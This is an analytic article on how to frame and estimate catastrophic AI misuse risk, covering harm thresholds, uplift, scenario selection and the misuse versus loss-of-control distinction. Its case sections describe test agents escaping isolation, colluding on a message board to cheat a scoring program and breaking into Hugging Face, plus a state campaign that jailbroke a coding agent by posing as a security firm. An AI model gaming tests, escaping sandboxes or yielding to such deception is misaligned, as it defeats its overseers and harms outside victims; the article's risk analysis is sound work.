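# How to reason about catastrophic misuse risk from advanced AI when experts disagree

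## What experts are asked to judge, and how far apart they are

Catastrophic misuse of AI is very large harm that a person or group deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. The most often cited examples are the deliberate release of a pathogen and a cyberattack on something many people depend on, such as a power grid. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Until there is proof, such decisions rest on estimates. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: if they act early, they may impose measures that fail or do harm, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed.

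Whether harm counts as misuse depends mainly on what the person intended. A driver who deliberately steers a lorry into a crowd misuses it, but a driver whose brakes fail on a hill does not, even if just as many people die.

Baseline risk is the probability or expected size of a harm if attackers had no AI help. Uplift is the improvement AI makes to an attacker's reach, speed or chance of success. Suppose burglars with crowbars break into ten houses a year in a town, which is the baseline, and then a shop starts to sell an electric lock pick that makes burglary easier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of uplift. For the burglars, "efficacy uplift" means that a larger share of break-ins succeed, "volume uplift" means that they attempt more of them, and "target uplift" means that they move on to richer, better defended houses.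 These effects multiply, so if the pick doubles both the attempts and the share that succeed, the town goes from ten burglaries a year to forty. A researcher who had measured only the success rate would have predicted twenty.

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. Suppose one shop in a town already sells a lock pick, and a second shop opens and sells the same one. The second shop's picks add thirty burglaries a year compared with a town that has only crowbars, but they may add none compared with the town on the day before the second shop opened. Both answers are correct, so readers can't interpret a figure for marginal risk unless its author states the comparison.

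### Why past cases are a poor guide

There are almost no past cases of catastrophic misuse to count, so its risk is hard to estimate the way a motor insurer prices a policy from crash records. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, they write, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound.

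That bound is loose, though. If an event has not happened in *n* years and its yearly probability stayed constant, we can rule out only probabilities above roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hypothetical 50 years without the event would rule out probabilities above about 6% a year, and it would take 1,000 years to rule out those above 0.3%. Aviation has a better record to draw on. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 aircraft-years. Engineers can defend a figure like that because they test the same parts repeatedly and airlines log an enormous number of hours on them.

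Even a long record would soon be out of date, because the technology changes within months. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Published conclusions become outdated just as quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns about AI and biology, given the studies and models of the time. The extra safeguards described above came within about a year. The two positions are compatible, since there may be no good evidence that a model is dangerous and none that it is safe, but anyone who quotes the 2024 conclusion today is applying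 it to different models.

Attackers also adapt to an AI system's safeguards, unlike earthquakes, which don't change with the building code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A success rate measured against last year's safeguards therefore covers only the tricks that testers tried then, and attackers may since have found others.

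So people fall back on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, so the upper quartile was 200 times the lower.

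Differences of a fraction of a percent matter when the event is this large. The web summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year in the probability of a terrorist-caused epidemic with roughly 10,000 expected deaths annually. Some of the spread in estimates may still be noise, because few people have any practice in telling one chance in 20,000 from one in 100. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

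### Writing a question that someone can answer

Some apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions, and this is the part that careful wording can remove. Murray and colleagues object to forecasts built on words such as "significantly", because hardly any outcome would prove them wrong. A forecast that damages will rise tenfold can fail in plain view. Before asking anyone for a number, the person who writes the question has to settle five things:

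1. How much harm counts, in what unit, and in one incident or added up?
2. Over what period?
3. Do accidents count, or only deliberate acts?
4. Which AI systems can attackers use, and which safeguards are in place?
5. Compared with what?

The amount of harm that counts as catastrophic varies widely. The outbreak panel used a threshold of 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, used more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, applies "catastrophic risk" to much smaller events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise that Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris, used the highest threshold of these.

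| Source | People | Money | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA (text of SB 53) | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion in property damage | a single incident |
| Parry and colleagues | at least 100,000 deaths | $1 trillion | one outbreak in 2028 |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million deaths | more than $100 billion | late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Rodriguez and Harris (2022 tournament) | at least 10% of humanity dead | none | any five-year span up to a set date |

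The human toll grows by a factor of about 16 million from the top row to the bottom. The rows also imply different trade-offs between money and lives. Dividing each threshold's dollar figure by its death count gives $10 million per death for the outbreak panel and $100,000 for the 272-expert survey. Which threshold is higher therefore depends on the kind of harm. A $300 billion loss with no deaths is catastrophic by the survey's money figure but falls well short of the panel's, while 300,000 deaths pass the panel's threshold but fall short of the survey's death count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that an expert may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture.

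SB 53 sets out no calculation for its casualty threshold, which changed during drafting. An earlier version used "more than 100 people", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted text uses 50. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, started at 100 deaths or serious injuries in the version that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises. The amended act uses California's figure, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

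SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to "a single incident", which matters a great deal for cyber. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and they warn against comparing that yearly total directly with the threshold. An AI system could add tens of billions to the total through small frauds without causing one incident that meets the statute's definition.

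Differences in time period are easier to handle because arithmetic can convert them. A constant yearly probability *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* years, so 0.3% a year is about 3% over ten. This assumes the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this quickly. In the 272-expert survey, the average estimate was a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Spread evenly, that is about 4.6% a year, or about fifteen times the outbreak panel's median. Much of the remaining gap could come from the survey's lower money threshold and its inclusion of cyberattacks. Nobody can say how much is real disagreement until both groups answer the same question.

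Parry and colleagues count laboratory leaks as well as attacks as "human-caused" outbreaks, whether or not anyone involved used an AI system, so the 0.3% figure is not an estimate of AI misuse. Two forecasters can both answer 0.3% when one is thinking of careless laboratories and the other of terrorists, and they would then disagree about nearly every policy on AI.

Two experts who agree about the world can give answers that differ severalfold if they assume different AI systems or safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. For a world in which AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus, the same experts' median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they assumed protections against users who trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and a law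 requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A question about misuse risk should also specify how people can access the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter it. They cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Anterola and colleagues account for access with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public reaches through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. They chose these values for illustration, so the multiplier serves as a reminder to specify access rather than a measurement of its effect.

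The estimates are hard to compare because the two studies define "baseline" differently. Murray and colleagues use it for attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey uses it for the forecast before any special assumption, which already includes whatever AI the experts expected in 2028. Subtracting the survey's 0.3% baseline from 1.5% therefore gives the effect of one additional capability, not the effect of AI as a whole.

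Company thresholds vary in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", with no definition of "material". Google DeepMind measures its cyber threshold against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe capabilities with no comparison, by Anterola and colleagues' classification. SB 53 excludes information that the public can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't discount its model's help because a rival's chatbot already provides it. The wording "publicly available research or tools" might allow that, which would bring back the lock-pick problem. Each developer could compare its model with its competitors' latest and truthfully report a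 small addition, while the total uplift kept rising.

### From a claim to a question

Take the claim "AI could enable a bioweapon". No event would refute "could", "AI" covers everything from a 2023 chatbot to systems that nobody has built, "enable" hides the comparison, and a bioweapon may kill nobody or millions. Here is one way to repair it, with the outbreak panel's death threshold and otherwise invented terms:

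> Between 1 January and 31 December 2028, will a person or group deliberately release a biological agent that kills at least 100,000 people within a year of its release? Assume that AI developers keep the safeguards they have at the start of 2028, and that nobody publishes the weights of a model more capable than those already open to download. Give one probability for that world, and another for a world that is the same except that attackers have no general-purpose AI and must rely on the internet, books and each other.

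The difference between the two answers is the risk that AI adds compared with a world without AI. If a forecaster gives 0.2% with AI and 0.05% without it (invented numbers), AI adds 0.15 percentage points. Only the first answer can be scored, because nobody will ever observe the world without AI, and it can be scored only if the assumptions about safeguards and weights hold. Scoring also requires a named body to rule on the death toll and on intent by a fixed date.

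Asking only whether the attackers used AI would not establish that AI made a difference, even if the answer were yes. Almost a billion people already use general-purpose AI in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and attackers in 2028 will probably use it as routinely as they use telephones.

Even when forecasts can be scored, the results may take a very long time to settle a disagreement. If 2028 passes without such an attack, the forecaster who said 1% will have given that outcome a 99% chance, and the one who said 0.005% will have given it 99.995%, so the result favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.01.

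The word "deliberately" in the repaired question excludes an outbreak that an AI system causes without anyone wanting it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with a weapon, but also cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. An estimate of "catastrophic risk" in the statute's sense therefore covers much more than misuse.

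## Is the danger in the system or in the person using it?

Most writers use "loss of control" for harm from an AI system acting in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. It needs different safeguards from misuse, because vetting users can keep a system from people who intend harm but can't stop it from causing unintended harm when a careful person uses it.

Two categories in Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts roughly match this distinction. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that requires a person to use AI, for instance to build malware, design a bioweapon or deploy autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm that could come about through misuse, accident or misalignment (when a system's goals differ from what its designers or users want). These capabilities include deception, persuasion, weapons design, cyber-offence and self-proliferation (a system's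 ability to spread copies of itself).

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The overlap is hard to avoid because "weapons and cyberattacks" describes something people do, while "dangerous capabilities" describes something a system can do. Adding the survey's estimates for the two categories could therefore count the same harm twice. A reader also can't work out how much of the "dangerous capabilities" estimate depends on malicious users, because the experts gave one number for all the routes to harm.

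### Four questions for sorting a case

It is easier to sort one specific harm at a time, with four questions:

| Question | Answer that points to misuse | Answer that points to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the harm? | The person who gave the system its task | Nobody who built, ran or used the system |
| Would it happen if every user meant well? | No | Yes |
| Would it happen if the system did only what it was told? | Yes | No |
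| Which safeguard would have stopped it? | One aimed at users, such as refusing requests or closing accounts | One aimed at the system, such as isolating it or limiting what it can reach |

The questions about well-meaning users and obedient systems are the most useful because each tests whether the harm would remain if one possible cause were removed. Two kinds of harm fit neither column. Some harms would happen even with well-meaning users and an obedient system, perhaps because competition pushes everyone to cut corners. Others need both a malicious user and a disobedient system, so removing either would prevent them.

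"Told" is ambiguous because a developer and a user can give a system opposite instructions. The simplest convention is to use the instructions of whoever set the task. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse to help burglars, but a burglar who claims to be a locksmith gets it to explain how a lock works and then uses the explanation in a burglary. The chatbot did what its user told it, so the burglary counts as misuse, even though the training failed.

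### Three cases

In mid-September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks largely by itself.) Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used the agent against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

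The four questions classify this attack as misuse, although people did only a small part of the work. People chose the targets and wanted the intrusions, and well-meaning users would never have started them. Perfect obedience would not have prevented the attack, because the agent was following instructions. The operators had split the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. A model that was harder to deceive might have stopped them, as might detecting and closing their accounts faster. This description of the attack comes from Anthropic, which could see only what happened on its own model, but the classification depends on who picked the targets rather than on the exact share of the work the AI did.

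The second incident began during a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured the hacking skills of several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

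The agents were trying to pass the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the inquiry they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and worked for days to get the scoring program to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the board came from a set that none of its models had ever solved, so many of them may have had no solution.

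The break-in was a loss of control. The testers meant well, and the break-in would not have happened if the agents had attacked only the practice target, as instructed. One agent recorded in its reasoning that the task "asks exploit target, not external HF" and paused, but another agent then posted an order to go ahead.

We can classify the Hugging Face break-in without knowing what the agents understood, because it is enough that neither the developer nor the testers intended it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI did not know it was hacking, but the reasoning that OpenAI published a month later makes it hard to believe that this was true of every agent. One of them described the attack as "arguably unauthorized".

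Of the four questions, the one about safeguards separates the two kinds of harm least reliably. Stronger isolation, a safeguard aimed at the system, would have stopped the agents. However, OpenAI (2026) also claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Guardrails on a public product have to deal with malicious customers too, so the same safeguard can work against both kinds of harm.

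A case can also fall between these two. Suppose a man with a grudge against a water company tells an agent to hurt the company in any way it can. Overnight, the agent disrupts the company's billing, as he hoped, but also shuts down a hospital's computers, which he never had in mind. The billing failure is plainly misuse. The hospital shutdown is harder to classify because the man's instruction set no limits. If the agent went through the hospital's computers to reach the company, it did what it was told, and the harm is misuse that went further than he imagined. If it hit the hospital by mistake, the harm required both his malice and its error.

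Rob Bensinger proposes a rule for such mixtures in a comment under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He imagines someone who tries to become dictator with the help of an AI that he can't control. Bensinger counts this as an accident, because a person's aims don't matter if he is completely unable to achieve them. The rule fits this example, because the AI might have run out of control whatever the person asked for. It fits the man with the grudge less well, because he set the agent to work out of malice, and fewer such men would mean fewer such incidents. An estimate of the harm to hospitals should therefore depend on both the number of malicious users and the agent's error rate.

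If a well-meaning person sets a broad goal and an AI agent takes dangerous steps to reach it, that would be loss of control rather than misuse. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* warns that agents with broad research objectives and weak oversight may take such steps without their supervisors requesting or expecting them. The same article states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, buying materials for one or releasing a pathogen. In cyber, by contrast, the espionage campaign and the July breach provide one real case each of misuse and loss of control.

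### Should the distinction be dropped?

Several writers think that the distinction does more harm than good, for different reasons.

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) classifies a disaster as misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if those in power did not want it and it happened through error. Grace then imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his firm thrive. He suspects that such systems will control everything in several hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. When the systems eventually devote all the universe's resources to propping up 21st-century businesses, all three labels fit. The AI's strange values prevailed, Bob knowingly chose the outcome, and lawmakers may have erred by leaving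 the choice to him. Grace concludes that it may make no sense to attribute such an outcome to one party's values, because several choices together produced it.

Asking who wanted the harm does fail in Bob's case, but the other questions work better. Bob wishes nobody ill, so well-meaning users would not prevent the outcome. If his system was told only to make the firm succeed, obedience would not prevent it either. The case belongs with the harms that need neither a malicious user nor a disobedient system. It also falls outside catastrophic misuse defined as *deliberate* harm, because Bob accepts the lost future as a side effect and does not aim at it.

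If catastrophes can have joint causes, as Grace points out, the shares of risk attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. In an imaginary set of 100 catastrophes, 30 need only a malicious user, 20 need only a disobedient system and 50 need both. Removing malicious users would prevent 80 of them, and making systems obedient would prevent 70. An analyst could truthfully say that 80% of the risk is misuse and 70% is loss of control. Each figure measures how much risk would be removed by fixing one cause, so the 50 joint cases count in both and the total is 150%.

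Krueger expects most of the existential risk from AI to come from people who deploy it recklessly, accepting some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. He argues that the labels "accident" and "misuse" misplace the blame, because the first makes an obvious danger sound unforeseeable and the second suggests a supervillain. He prefers to call most of the risk "structural". GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, uses the word for dangers that come from the way a technology shapes its surroundings and is shaped by them, such as AI's effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the example of fossil fuels, which change the climate even when they work as intended and nobody misuses them.

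Commenters on Krueger's post replied that people blame each other for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents but still blame on Boeing. To him, it is "structural" that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that people would think developers need only be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less cautious. Steven Byrnes added that newcomers tend to assume a catastrophe needs someone who wants it, so he needs a way to tell them he means one that nobody intends. Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options.

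The July breach gives Krueger some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an internal team had seen activity on the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. A break-in that the testers did not want can still be foreseeable. An estimate of the risk of losing control therefore has to include the chance that a developer notices a problem and carries on, not just the chance of a freak accident.

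Richard Ngo goes further than Krueger and suggests abandoning the distinction. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that people will misuse agents by telling them to go off and do something by themselves. After that first instruction, he says, misuse will look much the same as an agent that chose the harmful course on its own. The defences overlap too:

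- Developers have to monitor the behaviour of their models and of their users, with much of the same equipment.
- A model that hides its aims until the right moment poses a similar detection problem to one in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger.
- Secret messages from one AI that lead another to misbehave resemble the jailbreaks that humans write, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

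Ngo would rather sort threats by the size of the actor. Using bioweapons, a standard example of misuse, he argues that the right policy for terrorists may be the opposite of the right policy for states. Publishing a model's weights could help terrorists, but a state with a weapons programme will have AI anyway, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

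Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a similar position with a different argument. His main concern is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether humans or the machines use it. By superintelligence he means AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task. He thinks the focus on rogue AI has misled people, because those who find a machine rebellion implausible then dismiss the whole danger, including the risk that a cult asks a cooperative AI for a pandemic virus.

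Ngo is persuasive about defences. OpenAI's claim about its public guardrails, if true, is an example of the overlap he describes. His case is weaker for estimates, because the number of attackers affects how often someone gives the first instruction. An agent that someone has told to attack and one that strays into an attack may leave identical traces on a victim's network, but forecasters need different evidence to estimate how often each will happen. The "misaligned coalition" also leaves out some of the worst cases, such as a cult that wants to end the world rather than rule it. Nor does it fit the agents in the July breach, which sought access to pass a test. Sorting by size of actor is a useful addition, since a state and a lone attacker differ in almost every input to an estimate, but it doesn't address whether any malicious person is needed at all.

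### How obedience can raise the risk of misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that work on alignment often reduces the risk of harm from misaligned AI while increasing the risk of harm from misuse. They call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They focus on AGI, hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work.

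Anyone who wants to use an advanced AI system to cause a catastrophe needs it to follow a plan through many steps. If they can't control the system, they can't carry out the plan. A lack of alignment therefore protects the rest of the world from them, though not from the system itself, and alignment removes that protection by making the system follow their orders.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers face a tradeoff between the risk of takeover by an AI and the risk of tyranny by its owner, not the strict dilemma that some writers describe. They give three reasons. First, a system could serve the interests of everyone who matters morally, which would leave no outsiders to harm. Second, alignment comes in degrees, and a system might be aligned enough to prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely. It might also be aligned just enough to allow one disastrous act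 of misuse, but too little to prevent a takeover. Third, a system might keep the goals people first gave it, or it might update them whenever those people change their minds. Updating makes the system less likely to drift away from what those people want, but more useful to any of them who turns malicious.

In practice they expect the tradeoff to be real, because the techniques work for anyone who can apply them. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models more helpful and honest, but also more useful to a poisoner. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users keep finding ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Safety researchers also work on making systems corrigible, so that people can correct their goals from outside, but whoever gains control of a corrigible system can redirect it to a catastrophic goal.

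One objection is that a well-aligned system would refuse to take part in a massacre. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. They worry about partial success, where training makes a system controllable enough to be useful but leaves gaps in its resistance to misuse. This fairly describes today's models. The rest of their argument relies on a few current techniques and a technology that doesn't exist yet, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative".

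The espionage campaign is a small piece of evidence in their favour. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secrets that were public, and describes this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Ordinary customers want developers to fix this fault, but a more honest and reliable model would also have been more useful to the spies.

An analyst should therefore not assume that better alignment only reduces risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces a 2% risk from loss of control and a 1% risk from misuse. New training halves the loss-of-control risk to 1%, but it also makes the model more dependable for people who misuse it, which raises the misuse risk to 1.5%. If the two risks don't overlap, the total falls from 3% to 2.5%. An analyst who had left the misuse risk unchanged would have reported 2%.

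Some measures avoid the tradeoff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list independent risk assessments before release, identity checks on customers and less racing between developers. They see no clear reason why reducing one risk with such measures should raise the other.

### What the sorting changes in an estimate

Misuse needs a person who is willing to do it, so the estimate rises and falls with the number of such people who have access. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would attempt mass harm. A developer with 10 million users then has 100 would-be attackers. If it vets its customers and turns away 90 of them, the misuse estimate falls by up to 90%. The true reduction is probably smaller, since the ten who get through are likely to be the most capable. (These numbers are invented, and a real calculation would also need the number of attempts each person makes and their chance of success.)

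Vetting would do little about loss of control, because the customers who remain can cause it unintentionally. Its probability depends on how many agents are running, for how long, what they can reach and how closely people watch them. If the same developer's honest customers ran twice as many agents under the same conditions, the expected number of such incidents would roughly double, even if the number of attackers stayed the same. The July breach involved about 1,200 agents and no attackers.

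The harms people fear from AI misuse also have a baseline without AI. States spied on each other's computers long before Claude Code existed, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran chemical and biological weapons programmes in the 1990s. By Nielsen's account, the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and some members were trying to bring about the apocalypse, yet all its attacks had limited success. This history shows that some people are willing to do such harm and gives some idea of how far they get without AI.

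Loss of control cannot happen without AI systems, so AI adds all of the estimated risk.

Evidence about loss of control and evidence about misuse also come from different sources. Testers with no malicious intent can observe loss of control directly, as OpenAI's did by accident. They can also check whether a model would help an attacker, but no laboratory test can show how many attackers there are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misuse depends more on social conditions than a sudden AI takeover would, because people's motives, resources and access all affect whether misuse happens. A panel of only AI engineers therefore lacks some of the knowledge a misuse estimate needs, and specialists in terrorism or crime have to supply it.

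Developers' safety thresholds often describe every risk in terms of misuse. A threshold based on how much more a malicious person can do with a model than without it fits the espionage campaign, but it wouldn't fit the July breach even if the damage had been a thousand times greater, because there was no malicious person for the model to help.

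## Choosing the scenarios to assess

A question such as "Will someone deliberately release a biological agent that kills at least 100,000 people?" covers many different attacks. The attacker could be a cult, a government or a lone graduate student, and each would need different help from AI. Assessors therefore divide the risk into scenarios, each of which specifies an actor, a target, a means of attack, a chain of events and the resulting harm. In an invented example, a criminal gang (the actor) attacks a group of hospitals (the target) with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays (the means). The hospitals lose access to their records and turn ambulances away (the chain of events), and patients die (the harm).

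Nobody can assess every scenario, so a few have to stand for the rest.

### Lone attackers and states

A state weapons programme already has laboratories, trained staff and money, so AI might mainly save it time. A lone attacker has none of these, and AI might supply skills he could not get any other way. There are far more individuals than states, but most individuals would fail. A state is more likely to succeed, but it has to fear retaliation and the chance that a disease could spread to its own people.

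Experts disagree about how far a small group could get with a biological attack. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, judged that the technical barriers to an effective attack could be overcome, even by individuals. The limited success of Aum Shinrikyo, a far larger group, suggests that the barriers are harder to overcome than that.

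Experts who agree on the facts can still give different answers about how much AI helps "an attacker" if they picture different attackers. Suppose they all think that AI would raise a lone amateur's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and a state programme's from 60% to 66% (invented numbers). An expert who pictures the amateur will say that AI makes success ten times as likely, while one who pictures the state programme will say 1.1 times as likely. If they answer in percentage points instead, the increase is larger for the state programme (6 points) than for the amateur (0.9 points).

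*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, so an assessor can't assume that it always helps amateurs most. Each scenario therefore needs to specify one type of actor, so that experts know which type they are judging.

### From 560 combinations to nine

Murray and colleagues, who work mainly at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, choose cyber scenarios by combining lists of actors, targets and types of attack. The actors come from a five-level scale by RAND, a US research organisation, running from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The targets come from official lists of critical infrastructure, such as the US list of 16 sectors. There are seven types of attack, including phishing (deceptive messages) and malware. With the US list,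 this gives 5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations.

They first narrow down the combinations, keeping attacks that have been common and removing unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. They then check that the remaining scenarios include some attacks that AI could make more skilful, some that it could make more numerous, and some that it could make possible for the first time, for instance by probing so fast and widely that defences which used to be sufficient fail.

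When the team applied the method, it grouped the sectors into broader types of target. It also rewrote the list of attacks with cybersecurity experts, because phishing, for example, is only one step in an attack. It removed near-duplicates and any scenario in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference. Nine scenarios remained:

| Actor level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Email fraud |
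| OC2 | The same | Data theft with bought passwords |
| OC2 | The same | Theft of logins, to sell access to other criminals |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| OC3 | A small company | Ransomware |
| OC3 | A large company | Ransomware |
| OC4 | A small infrastructure facility | Sabotage |
| OC4 | A large infrastructure facility | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage |

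The ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, as do the sabotage scenarios. Comparing the scenarios within each group shows whether AI lets the same attackers attack larger, better-defended victims.

This set of nine scenarios suits the study's purpose of estimating yearly economic damage. It is less suitable for assessing catastrophic misuse, because most of the scenarios are ordinary crimes and the study measures harm only in dollars, although it acknowledges that attacks on infrastructure could kill people. In the study's models, the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The team had already removed scenarios in which it expected AI to help very little, so that proportion can't be applied to cyberattacks in general.

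Real attacks don't always fit one row. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code is closest to the last row, but it also targeted technology companies and financial institutions, which the study groups with the targets of ordinary crime. An assessor who read that row literally would have counted only part of the campaign.

To draw conclusions about the whole risk, Murray and colleagues also need to know how much of it each scenario represents. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $1 billion a year in damage from AI-assisted sabotage, and assessors believe that their two sabotage scenarios account for a fifth of it. The limit for those two scenarios is then $200 million. If they really account for only a tenth, total damage could reach $2 billion before the two scenarios exceeded their limit. (These numbers are invented too.)

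### Starting from the AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system instead of the attacker. It adapts a method that engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use to trace how things could go wrong and estimate how likely each path is. Assessors work through the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and "affordances" (roughly, what it is connected to and can act on), and the parts of society and nature it could damage. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone rose to its highest plausible level.

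Assessors can then look at combinations. For example, logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system might together allow an attack that no two of them would allow. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the group. Twenty items make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every possible harm, so their assessors sample the possibilities, prioritise the most severe threats, and record why they think they have sampled enough. The method favours breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" often matters more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios "potentially overwhelming".

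Adding a scenario can raise the result but never lower it, because the method's summary uses the highest risk level that assessors find for each group of items. A team that writes fifty scenarios will tend to report a higher risk than a team that writes ten, even for the same system. Each assessment carries a code for its depth, which readers should check before comparing two systems.

The two methods work well together because an assessor can use the broad one to draw up a long list of scenarios and SaferAI's filters to shorten it. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that ready-made categories can keep assessors from imagining unusual risks, so it helps to ask a few people for scenarios before they see any list.

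### Working backwards and forwards

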